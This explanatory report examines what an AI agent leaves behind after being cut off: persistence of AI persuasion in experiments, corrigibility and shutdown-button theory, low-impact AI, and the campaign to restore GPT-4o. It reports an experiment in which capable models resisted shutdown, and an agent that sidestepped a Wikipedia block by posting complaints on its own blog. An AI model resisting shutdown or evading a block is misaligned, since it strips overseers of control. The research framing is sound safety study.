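# What an AI agent leaves behind when it is cut off: persuaded people, published content, reputation and commitments

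## What a cut-off stops and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is a computer program, usually running on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages, publishing text, editing software or placing orders. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, can normally stop it by switching it off or by withdrawing the accounts, keys and permissions it uses. The cut-off is the moment the agent loses the power to act. Many researchers have asked whether a cut-off would work, and in particular whether a capable agent might resist it. Fewer have asked what remains afterwards: the people the agent persuaded, the text it published, the reputation it earned and the promises it made in its operator's name.

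In Foma's blog post *Closing this account* (1 December 2026), an AI agent announced that its operator was ending its public accounts. For about five months the agent had run a blog and accounts on Bluesky, a social network, and GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss code. After the post, it would publish no more articles, Bluesky replies or comments on other people's code under that name. The blog stayed online, with its articles and the working code in them. The agent's comments on bugs in other people's projects also stayed up, and a few of those bugs were still open. According to the post, a few readers had also changed what they checked next after reading something there.

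All of this comes from the agent itself. No independent confirmation has turned up, and a claim about readers' habits would be hard for anyone to check. Foma lost its ability to act in public under one name, but the operator did not switch it off. According to the post, it was a "Hermes agent" before the experiment and would remain one, working in private. The term probably refers to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source framework for running agents.

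Some cut-offs are narrower still. In March 2026 a Wikipedia administrator blocked TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for automated editing. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, operated the agent. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reported that the block covered even the agent's own discussion page. The agent then published complaints about the editors on its own blog, and 404 Media based *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* on those posts. The posts were new acts through a channel Wikipedia didn't control, so they count as a gap in the cut-off rather than part of its aftermath.

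### What the agent has already stored elsewhere

A cut-off prevents an agent's future acts but doesn't remove what its earlier acts left elsewhere, such as in a reader's memory, on another company's server, in a supplier's order book, or on the list of people who may change a piece of software. Someone who learned from Foma's blog to check a setting will keep checking it after the agent is removed, because they remember the reason and don't need the agent to remind them.

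The same town could have three different histories. In the first, the agent never runs. In the second, it runs for 60 days and its operator then cuts it off. In the third, it keeps running. The benefit of the cut-off is the difference between the second and third histories, while what the agent leaves behind is the difference between the first and second. Making the cut-off faster and more certain reduces what the agent leaves behind only if the cut-off happens earlier.

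This report uses *legacy* to mean the effects of an agent's earlier acts that continue after the cut-off without any further act by the agent. A legacy can be good or bad. If Foma's bug reports were right, for example, they will help the people who fix those bugs next year.

Researchers can measure how long an AI's influence on people's beliefs lasts by its *retention*, the share of the average persuasive effect that they can still detect after a given time. Suppose that people who talked with an AI average 10 percentage points (pp) higher than a control group on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with some claim, and that a month later the gap is 4 pp. Retention at one month is then 40%. Because retention is calculated from averages, this does not necessarily mean that 40% of people stayed persuaded. Retention would be 40% if everyone kept two-fifths of the shift, or if two in five people kept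 all of it and the rest returned to where they had started.

Persuaded people also talk to others. The *transmission rate*, R, is the average number of further people whom each persuaded person persuades. If an agent persuades 1,000 people and R is 0.2, those people persuade 200 more, who persuade 40, who persuade 8, and so on until the chain dies out at a total of about 1,250. In general, N people persuaded directly become

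N × (1 + R + R² + …) = N / (1 − R)

so long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the total is double the starting number, and at 0.9 it is ten times as large. At 1 or above the spread sustains itself, and only the supply of people still open to persuasion limits it. The formula assumes that an argument works as well at third hand as at first, which is generous to the agent.

### Three questions to ask of a lasting effect

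"Irrevocable" is a tempting word for all this, and mostly the wrong one. Three questions sort the cases better:

1. Does the effect need the agent in order to continue?
2. Does it fade by itself?
3. Who can undo it, and at what cost?

Some effects last only while the agent is running, so a cut-off ends them. Foma's exchanges on Bluesky were of this kind because they needed Foma to keep replying. These effects are not part of what the agent leaves behind, although losing them can harm people who had come to depend on them.

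A belief can have lasting effects even if it fades. If a belief loses half its strength every month, less than 2% of it is left after six months. But if the believer signed a petition or sold a house in the second month, the signature and the sale do not fade with it. A belief can also persist in a population while weakening in each person who holds it, if it reaches new people quickly enough.

Whether an action can be undone depends on who would undo it and at what cost, and people often leave both out. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing an agent's actions somewhat as an insurer prices risks, includes both in its definition of a "side-effect-bearing" action. A contract names in advance a list of things outside the agent, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments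 and security permissions. An action is side-effect-bearing if it changes the likely state of at least one of these, compared with doing nothing, and if the agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within time and cost limits that the contract also sets. The proposal does not price the agent's internal reasoning.

The words "the agent alone" matter after a cut-off because the agent can no longer reverse anything. While it was running, it might have cancelled an order with one message. Now a person has to discover that the order exists, establish that they may cancel it, and pay whatever the supplier charges. A cut-off can therefore make the agent's actions harder and more expensive to undo, particularly if the agent kept the only good records.

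Older research on side effects had already grouped irreversible effects with those that are only difficult to reverse. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, refers to effects "that are irreversible or difficult to reverse". One of its environments is based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good. Outside such puzzles, someone could nearly always move the box with enough effort. The same paper includes a suggestion to define a side effect as the effort needed to return to an earlier state, which fits these cases better.

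An effect is irrevocable only if it continues without the agent, does not fade, and cannot be undone by anyone. For example, if an agent publishes a trade secret, lawyers may get the copies deleted, but they cannot make it a secret again. An effect is reversible with effort if it stays until someone removes it. A forgotten permission to change software is like this. Removing it may take five minutes, so most of the effort is in noticing it. An effect is fading if it shrinks without anyone acting. The operator could easily delete Foma's blog, but removing any copies that other people have made would be much harder.

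### Why accepting shutdown is not enough

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the standard account of what a good off-switch requires. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or shut it down, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they ask for a suitable utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes so that the agent picks the act with the highest expected score. An agent with this function should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

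In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. In the simplest version, only the agent's last act determines whether it counts as shut down. Even if that act is perfectly obedient, it leaves in place whatever the agent did in the first step.

Under one of their attempted solutions, the agent ignores the mess a shutdown would leave, even when its shutdown score counts that mess. The solution, taken from Armstrong, makes the agent indifferent to the button. The agent gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a separate shutdown score plus a correction if somebody does. The correction makes the expected total equal to what the agent would have expected without the press. The agent then has no reason to give up points to influence the button, and it does shut down when told. Suppose this agent is choosing between two suppliers.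 An order with supplier A is worth 101 points if the agent keeps running, but somebody must supervise the order to the end, and a shutdown halfway would leave a mess that the shutdown score puts at −5,000. An order with supplier B is worth 100 points and would leave no mess, so its shutdown score is 0. If the agent is shut down, the correction adds 5,101 points to A and 100 to B. A therefore totals 101 and B totals 100 whether or not the button is pressed, and the agent orders from A.

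The supplier example is invented, but the algebra comes from Soares and colleagues, who prove that the agent takes the ordinary gain however small it is and however large the loss at shutdown. Until the shutdown button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it never will be. They worried about heavy machinery that would ignore the button because the agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make it obey, and this is one of their reasons for rejecting the design. The same reasoning applies to any loose end that an agent could have avoided by giving up a small gain.

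They also saw that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent already at work. If it has begun to put up a building, it is unclear whether it should drop the controls of its machines at once, with people standing nearby, or first take down what it has built. Taking the building down would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days, and during that time it would not be cut off.

Later work has mostly made the demand for obedience more precise. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks for an agent that shuts down on request in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He doubts that anyone has shown this to be hard to achieve in the cases that matter most, where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable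 of thirteen models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Other researchers then removed the resistance in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Even if Thorstad is right and operators can rely on a clean stop, the agent leaves just as much behind.

Corrigibility does not guarantee that people end up better off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves for a one-round game that an agent can meet the shutdown criteria and still leave the human worse off in expectation, and that an agent can do good on average while violating them. His design therefore keeps separate scores in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first, low impact fourth and usefulness last. The closest thing to a condition on what happens after shutdown is caution, a term Carey and Everitt (2023) use in *Human Control*. *Corrigibility Transformation*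 (2025) paraphrases it as ensuring that shutdown does not cause harm. In Nayebi's one-round version, this means that an immediate shutdown must not have negative expected value. That covers harm from the shutdown itself, such as a crane dropping its load when the power goes, but not the lasting effects of the agent's earlier actions, because a one-round game does not include any.

For those months the better yardstick is in Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They give the AI a score of the form

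U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R (here a penalty, unrelated to the transmission rate) measures the AI's effect on the world, and μ sets how heavily that effect weighs. Their baseline for R is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. One version takes a vast number of varied facts, among them the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and asks how far the AI's existence shifts the probability of any combination of them. Another asks how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run. They compare this to a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. If nobody today can tell whether that person lived, the person's impact was surely low.

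This comparison counts everything in the legacy, whether or not the AI is still running when the observer looks. An agent could obey its off-switch instantly on day 60 and still do terribly on R because of what it did on day 1. But R has to be built in beforehand and can't repair anything afterwards, and nobody has a settled formula for it. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and still called a formal definition elusive. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the mere fact that an AI did something might be reported and passed on, so doing nothing may be the only way to have a low impact. To get useful work out of the AI, they suggest leaving the content of its messages out of the penalty, but they warn that the messages can then still be very dangerous. That exemption covers most of what an agent does if its work consists of talking, publishing and ordering.

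### An invented agent

Real cases like Foma's come without reliable numbers, so an invented agent will serve for the estimates. It runs for 60 days. In that time it:

- holds 100,000 persuasive conversations, about 1,670 a day, each with a different person;
- publishes 200 articles;
- earns a trusted role in a software project, with permission to approve other people's changes;
- places 40 supply orders of $5,000 each, $200,000 in all, in its operator's name.

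At the end of day 60, the operator withdraws every credential and switches the agent off. The agent does not resist, and no copy of it runs anywhere else. Experiments on persuasion provide evidence about what effect the conversations still have, and contract law bears on who has to pay for the orders.

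## How long people stay persuaded by an AI

In recent experiments, one conversation with an AI moved people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points on average. More than half of that shift had usually disappeared after a month, and in the longest follow-up, about 14% of the shift remained after a median of ten months. These experiments resemble a cut-off, although nobody designed them that way, because the AI argues with a person about a subject, usually once, and then stops before researchers measure the remaining effect.

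### How researchers measure persistence

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation. Everyone rates the statement again right afterwards, and once more weeks or months later. If the news changes people's minds in the meantime, it does so in both groups, so the gap between them still measures the effect of the conversation.

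The better experiments use an active control, in which the control group also talks to a chatbot, but about a neutral topic. People's answers can shift a little just from answering the same question twice or from spending fifteen minutes typing to a chatbot. An active control removes both effects from the result.

The hardest problem is that many participants never return for the follow-up survey. Suppose half of the persuaded people kept a shift of 8 pp and the other half kept none, so the true average is 4 pp. If those who kept none have also lost interest in the subject and skip the survey, the researchers will see an average near 8 pp. They can check whether equal shares of each experimental group returned, give more weight to returners who resemble the missing people, or assume the worst and count everyone missing as having gone back to their first answer.

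### The longest follow-up

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked for their views on one of ten UK policy proposals. They then paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants in the persuasive conversations did not learn whether their partner was human. These text conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

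The human persuaders included crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat every group, including the crowd workers by 8.2 percentage points and the debaters by 4.6. It seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

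In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. In the three studies on political opinions, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the same proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. For the proposals they rated again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On average, someone who began at 50 on the scale rose to about 63 after talking with the AI and was back at about 52 at the follow-up.

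The AI's remaining lead over the human persuaders was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate that the AI retained 14% of its persuasive effect and the humans 5%, but they claim only that the AI retained at least as large a share as the humans did.

There are reasons to be careful with the 1.9 pp figure. The researchers preregistered the original experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, but did not preregister the follow-up. The figure also combines conversations from about five months earlier with others from about ten months earlier. Equal shares of the AI and human groups came back, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for missing people, but those checks support the comparison between AI and humans better than the comparison with the control group. If the 31% who did not return had kept none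 of the persuasive effect, the average would be nearer 1.3 pp and retention nearer 10%.

Still, a small effect after so long is evidence that some of the original shift was real. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a difference lasting months doesn't fit well with two common suspicions about survey experiments, that participants weren't paying attention or that they told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

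A fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a fundraising firm. Compared with a control group that had neutral conversations, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either. But the charity keeps the first donations, and the 1,528 people who talked with the AI gave about £325 more in total than they would have after neutral conversations.

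### What remains after about a month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. A month later, they followed up on conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from one of their three experiments. Each participant could have two conversations. The effect of the first fell from 8.80 to 3.17 percentage points and that of the second from 8.99 to 3.75, so 36% and 42% of the effects remained.

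Some participants in the same experiment read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message's initial effect was 6.05 pp, almost 3 pp smaller than the conversation's. A month later its effect was 3.00 pp, less than 0.2 pp smaller than the conversation's. The estimate for the message is less precise than the one for the conversation, but the data from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give little reason to think that arguing with a chatbot has a larger lasting effect than reading a short text.

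*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for candidates in real elections. The researchers re-interviewed participants in the US presidential experiment more than a month later and estimated how much of each person's immediate change remained. For preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the estimate was 34%, with an interval from 23% to 44%. About 16% of the participants didn't return, and the estimate fell to 25% when the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their first answer.

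Lin and colleagues followed changes within individuals because a plain comparison of the two groups would often miss a faded effect. In their simulations, the plain comparison detected persistence in 41% of the settings they tried, and their method detected it in 85%. But unlike the other methods, theirs does not rely only on random assignment. If someone warms to a candidate during the survey for a reason unrelated to the AI and stays warmer, that also raises the estimate. Lin and colleagues accept that the analysis is correlational, but they think such cases are rare because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. The plain comparison gave a similar retention of 26% for candidate preference, but that result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

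The highest retention figure for a political opinion comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from his own experience, and a control group watched an unrelated video. After five weeks, the chatbot's effect on a five-point scale had fallen from 0.363 points to 0.206, and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196. Retention was therefore about 57% for the chatbot and 56% for the video. About a third of the participants did not return, and if the effect had disappeared completely in that group, the chatbot's retention would be closer to 37%.

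| Study | Time since exposure | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, first conversation | 1 month | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp | 36% |
| Same study, second conversation | 1 month | 8.99 pp | 3.75 pp | 42% |
| Same study, written message | 1 month | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidate preference | over 1 month | | | 34% (individual changes) |
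| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 of a scale point | 0.206 of a scale point | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |

Newer models may persuade people more strongly at first. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found that the models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements, whereas the 2025 experiments had found the two about equal. A stronger initial effect does not necessarily mean that more of it lasts. In the September 2026 follow-up, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from more than 5 percentage points to 1.5.

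### Two results that did not fade

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI persuasion. In it, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, which used evidence to answer the reasons they gave for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to a passage from the paper quoted by Nieman Lab.

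The exact numbers may change. On 29 September 2026, the paper's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), gained correction files. The archive's summary now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

If the result holds, the quality of the facts can't be the whole explanation. In *Just the facts*, a later test with 1,297 people, the debunking effect still appeared after most of the changes the researchers made to the conversations, so it does not seem to depend on one detail of the method. But the AI in the 2026 policy experiments also relied on large numbers of facts, and most of its effect disappeared.

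A more likely explanation is what people hear afterwards. Most journalists, teachers and neighbours will agree with someone who stops believing the Moon landings were faked, but a person whom an AI has persuaded to support a tax policy goes back to the same party, friends and news that shaped the old opinion. Another possible explanation is that a conspiracy theory is a factual claim, so someone who has seen its main evidence fail may have no reason to believe it again. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other, for example by having the same AI argue with one group about conspiracy theories and another about policy, then following both groups for a year.

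Changes in moral judgements may also last, although the evidence is much thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then pushed them towards a milder or a stricter view of some of the acts, and 47 participants returned about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up.

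Measured against the control conversations, the effect neither grew nor faded between the second and third surveys, though Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger. Ratings of the acts fell by 0.17 in both the lenient group and the control conversations. The chatbot always pushed people back towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on their own, but the researchers report that they checked for this and ruled it out. A sample of 47 people over two weeks can't establish that shifts in moral views fade more slowly than shifts in political ones.

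### The shape of the decay

The simplest model of fading is a constant rate of loss. If an effect loses a share d of its remaining strength every month, then retention after t months is

retention = (1 − d)^t

The one-month results of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest a loss of about 60%, so d = 0.6. At that rate, about 0.01% of the effect (0.4 to the tenth power) would remain after ten months. An initial effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to about 0.001 pp, which no survey could detect, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured 1.9 pp.

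The loss therefore seems to slow down. A fall from 40% after one month to 14% after ten requires a loss of only about 11% of the remaining effect each month. The effect would halve in about 23 days at the first month's rate and in about six months at the later rate.

However, two measurements can't determine the shape of the curve. Most of the shift may fade quickly and the rest may never fade. If 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% shrinks by 70% each month, the curve passes through the same two measurements. The table compares the three models.

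| Months since the conversation | Loses 60% every month | Loses 60% in the first month, then 11% a month | Fades to a permanent 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | almost 0 | 3% | 14% |

The second and third models make the same prediction for ten months but very different ones for two years. An agent's influence on opinions would nearly vanish under one model and last indefinitely under the other. A follow-up after two years could distinguish between them, and another at two or three months would help because their predictions also differ then.

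These calculations combine results from different studies. The one-month figures come from conversations with GPT-4o around the end of 2024, while the ten-month figure comes from newer models, with different participants, issues and control group. If the newer conversations had kept 57% of their effect after a month, as Chen and colleagues found in their study, the later loss would be about 14% a month. The confidence interval on the 1.9 pp also allows for retention of about 3% to 26%. Even 3% is far above 0.01%, so the conclusion that the loss slows is more certain than any particular curve.

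### What lengthens or shortens retention

Psychologists have long held that an opinion lasts longer if the person has thought the arguments through. If so, an AI that sends long messages within a second should have shorter-lived effects, because the reader has little time to look for objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expected this might happen, but they found no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than the human persuaders' effects. In the 2025 experiment, the 200-word written message kept a larger share of its effect than the conversation did, which doesn't fit the theory either, since a conversation would seem to demand more thought.

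*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, had an older chatbot argue with participants about free trade and legalising the sale of kidneys, then followed up after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The overall change in attitudes was still present at eighteen weeks, but by seven weeks only the arguments in story form still had a separate effect. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If this pattern is general, people can keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. That would make the opinion harder to correct, because a rebuttal would address an argument the person no longer remembers.

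Repeated contact could matter more than anything in a single conversation, but researchers have hardly measured it. Most experiments expose people to the AI only once. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 conversation turns with measures of persuasion after each session, should help researchers study this. As a rough illustration, suppose that an agent talks with the same person three times at monthly intervals, that each conversation adds 10 pp, and that the effects fade as in the middle column of the table. Just after the third conversation, the person would have moved by 10 + 4 + 3.6, or about 17.6 pp. This assumes that the effects add up, although the third conversation may well repeat the first.

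A cut-off stops the agent from providing this kind of reinforcement, but other sources still can, such as a group of people who campaign for the same cause. The invented agent talked once with each of 100,000 people, so the single-dose experiments are the right guide to how long its effects last.

Later correction could shorten the effect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports that a corrective conversation reversed beliefs that an AI had newly created. Reaching the right people is the difficulty for an operator, who would need a record of whom the agent talked to and what it told them, as well as permission to contact them again.

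People are unlikely to notice false claims by themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

### Canvassers and schools

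Door-to-door canvassing is the closest human comparison for a single conversation with an AI. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in Miami for talks of about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to connect it with what transgender people go through. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. The effect on attitudes towards transgender people was still there three months later. Voters also remained more supportive of a law against discrimination after the researchers had shown them opposing arguments, which suggests that the effect of a short conversation can survive a counter-message.

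The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments left no detectable effect, although some were professional canvassers. They argued about policies, in text rather than face to face, and the follow-up came after five to ten months instead of three. Any of these could explain the difference.

The technique is a weaker explanation. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions largely on training materials from the canvassing research, and their chatbot had the highest retention of the AI conversations in the first table. But the teacher's video, which involved no conversation, had equally high retention. The subject or the participants probably account for more of that result than the technique. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told their models to imitate this style of canvassing, the models were less persuasive at the outset than when simply told to be persuasive.

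Years of exposure can have a much larger lasting effect. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans by year of birth. Those who grew up under the Nazi regime were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme anti-Semitic views. The regime had ended more than fifty years earlier, and for much of that time West German schools, courts and newspapers had contradicted what it taught. The effect was largest in districts where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914.

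Nobody assigned these Germans to their schools at random, so other differences between generations may explain part of the gap. Unlike any AI agent in the experiments, the regime also reached people as children, over years, through school, the Hitler Youth, radio and film, and it silenced those who disagreed. An agent that tutored the same children every day for several years would resemble that case more closely than a 14-minute conversation does, but no experiment has yet followed people through anything similar.

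## Followers who act for a withdrawn AI system

Some users write posts, sign petitions, help newcomers and cancel subscriptions on behalf of an AI system, and they may carry on after the operator has withdrawn it. This report calls them followers. A person whose opinion has shifted by two points after ten months will rarely do any of this. Followers can recruit others, so their number doesn't have to shrink over time as an average shift in opinion does. They can also press the operator to bring the system back, which would end the cut-off. In August 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o got the model back within days.

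### The campaign for GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT, and most users could no longer choose GPT-4o. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reported that some users complained that the new model's replies were "sterile", while others grieved for what they called a friend and confidant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon restored GPT-4o for paying Plus subscribers. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o, but he didn't say how long it would stay available.

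OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time in 2026 and did not restore it, despite protests from users. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said it had restored GPT-4o the year before because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that newer models now offered more warmth and creative help. A petition to keep GPT-4o passed 20,000 signatures. Users in China, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks because the country blocks it, reportedly wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, 2026).

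The campaign has continued since then. IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report from October, reported 23,930 signatures on the main petition. A supporter had started it in April 2025, before the first withdrawal. On 28 February 2026, some thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. In October, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI make this its policy for retired models. IT之家 found no reply from OpenAI to the petition, the vigil or either proposal.

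Over the same period, campaigners asked for less and less. In August 2025 they wanted GPT-4o back, and in September they wanted OpenAI to stop passing some of their conversations to a different model without telling them. By February 2026, a second petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asked for the weights under a licence limited to non-commercial research. The July coalition added a fallback, asking OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights if it had not decided whether to publish them.

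Far fewer people seem to have supported these later requests. *Save GPT-4o* had 472 signatures by October. A separate petition for open weights had 1,234 the day after the retirement, according to its organiser's update, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026).

The campaign's figures are much larger. In a case file from May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) claimed 300,000 posts in the movement's first three weeks and more than a million in total, along with 645 survey respondents and over 1,300 personal testimonies. But its analysis covered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Reposts, posts in other languages and posts without the hashtag might explain part of the gap, although the file doesn't include this explanation. The community also reported that 95% of respondents with health conditions who tried another model found that it could not replace GPT-4o. Campaigners ran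 the survey, and the people who missed the model most were probably the most likely to answer it.

Campaigners also dispute OpenAI's 0.1% figure. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) argues that the company divided by all of its roughly 800 million users, most of whom had no access to GPT-4o because they didn't pay. The objection has some merit, since 0.1% of 800 million would still be 800,000 people. But even if all 23,930 people who signed the petition had been current users, they would be only about 3% of that number, so most people who still preferred GPT-4o in January apparently did not even sign a petition.

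GPT-4o also kept running outside the ordinary ChatGPT app for most of 2026. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Developers could still pay to use it through the API, which lets other programs call a model. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version to end on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled in November from the companies' own pages, gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for the remaining versions and slightly later dates for some speech models.

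The campaign is therefore an imperfect example of what an AI system leaves behind. BlueBeba held a live video session with GPT-4o two days before publishing the October proposal, and so was not acting on memory alone. It will not be clear until after January 2027 how long the campaign lasts when nobody can renew their attachment by talking with the model.

### Attachment, work and self-interest

The best independent evidence on what motivated the protesters is Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai collected public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest, 6 to 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and recorded which of ten kinds of content it contained.

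About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% showed dependence on it at work, and about 6% showed both. One user had built a creative business around the model and called its sudden removal a "huge blow". Another had named the companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Attachment was the most common theme Lai could identify, but nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten kinds.

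To examine how complaint became protest, Lai used a computer to search each post for words about losing a choice and, separately, for words about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7% also made a claim about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Only 31 posts used the strongest words, such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those made a claim about rights. Words of grief and betrayal were no more common in these 31 posts than elsewhere. Lai interprets the results to mean that the forced switch turned separate complaints into a collective protest about rights. Psychologists call this kind of response reactance, in which people resist more when somebody openly takes a freedom away.

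The data are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it, and Lai presents the figures as associations. Some of the link may come from vocabulary, since writing that a company "forced" a model on someone is already close to the language of rights. Every post carried a campaign hashtag, so the sample excludes users who disliked the switch but kept quiet. The #keep4o movement nevertheless cites the study as proof that the revolt was mathematically predictable and that losing GPT-4o triggers a "neurological" bereavement, although Lai took no neurological measurements.

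It is unclear whether any of this counts as influence by GPT-4o, because customers often object when a company replaces something they pay for with something they like less. The #Keep4o Community proposed a settlement familiar to software companies, a paid "legacy tier" with a daily limit on use. By the campaign's own count, 44% of the posts with a clear theme were about the company's power over its models, and 38% were about the value of the model itself.

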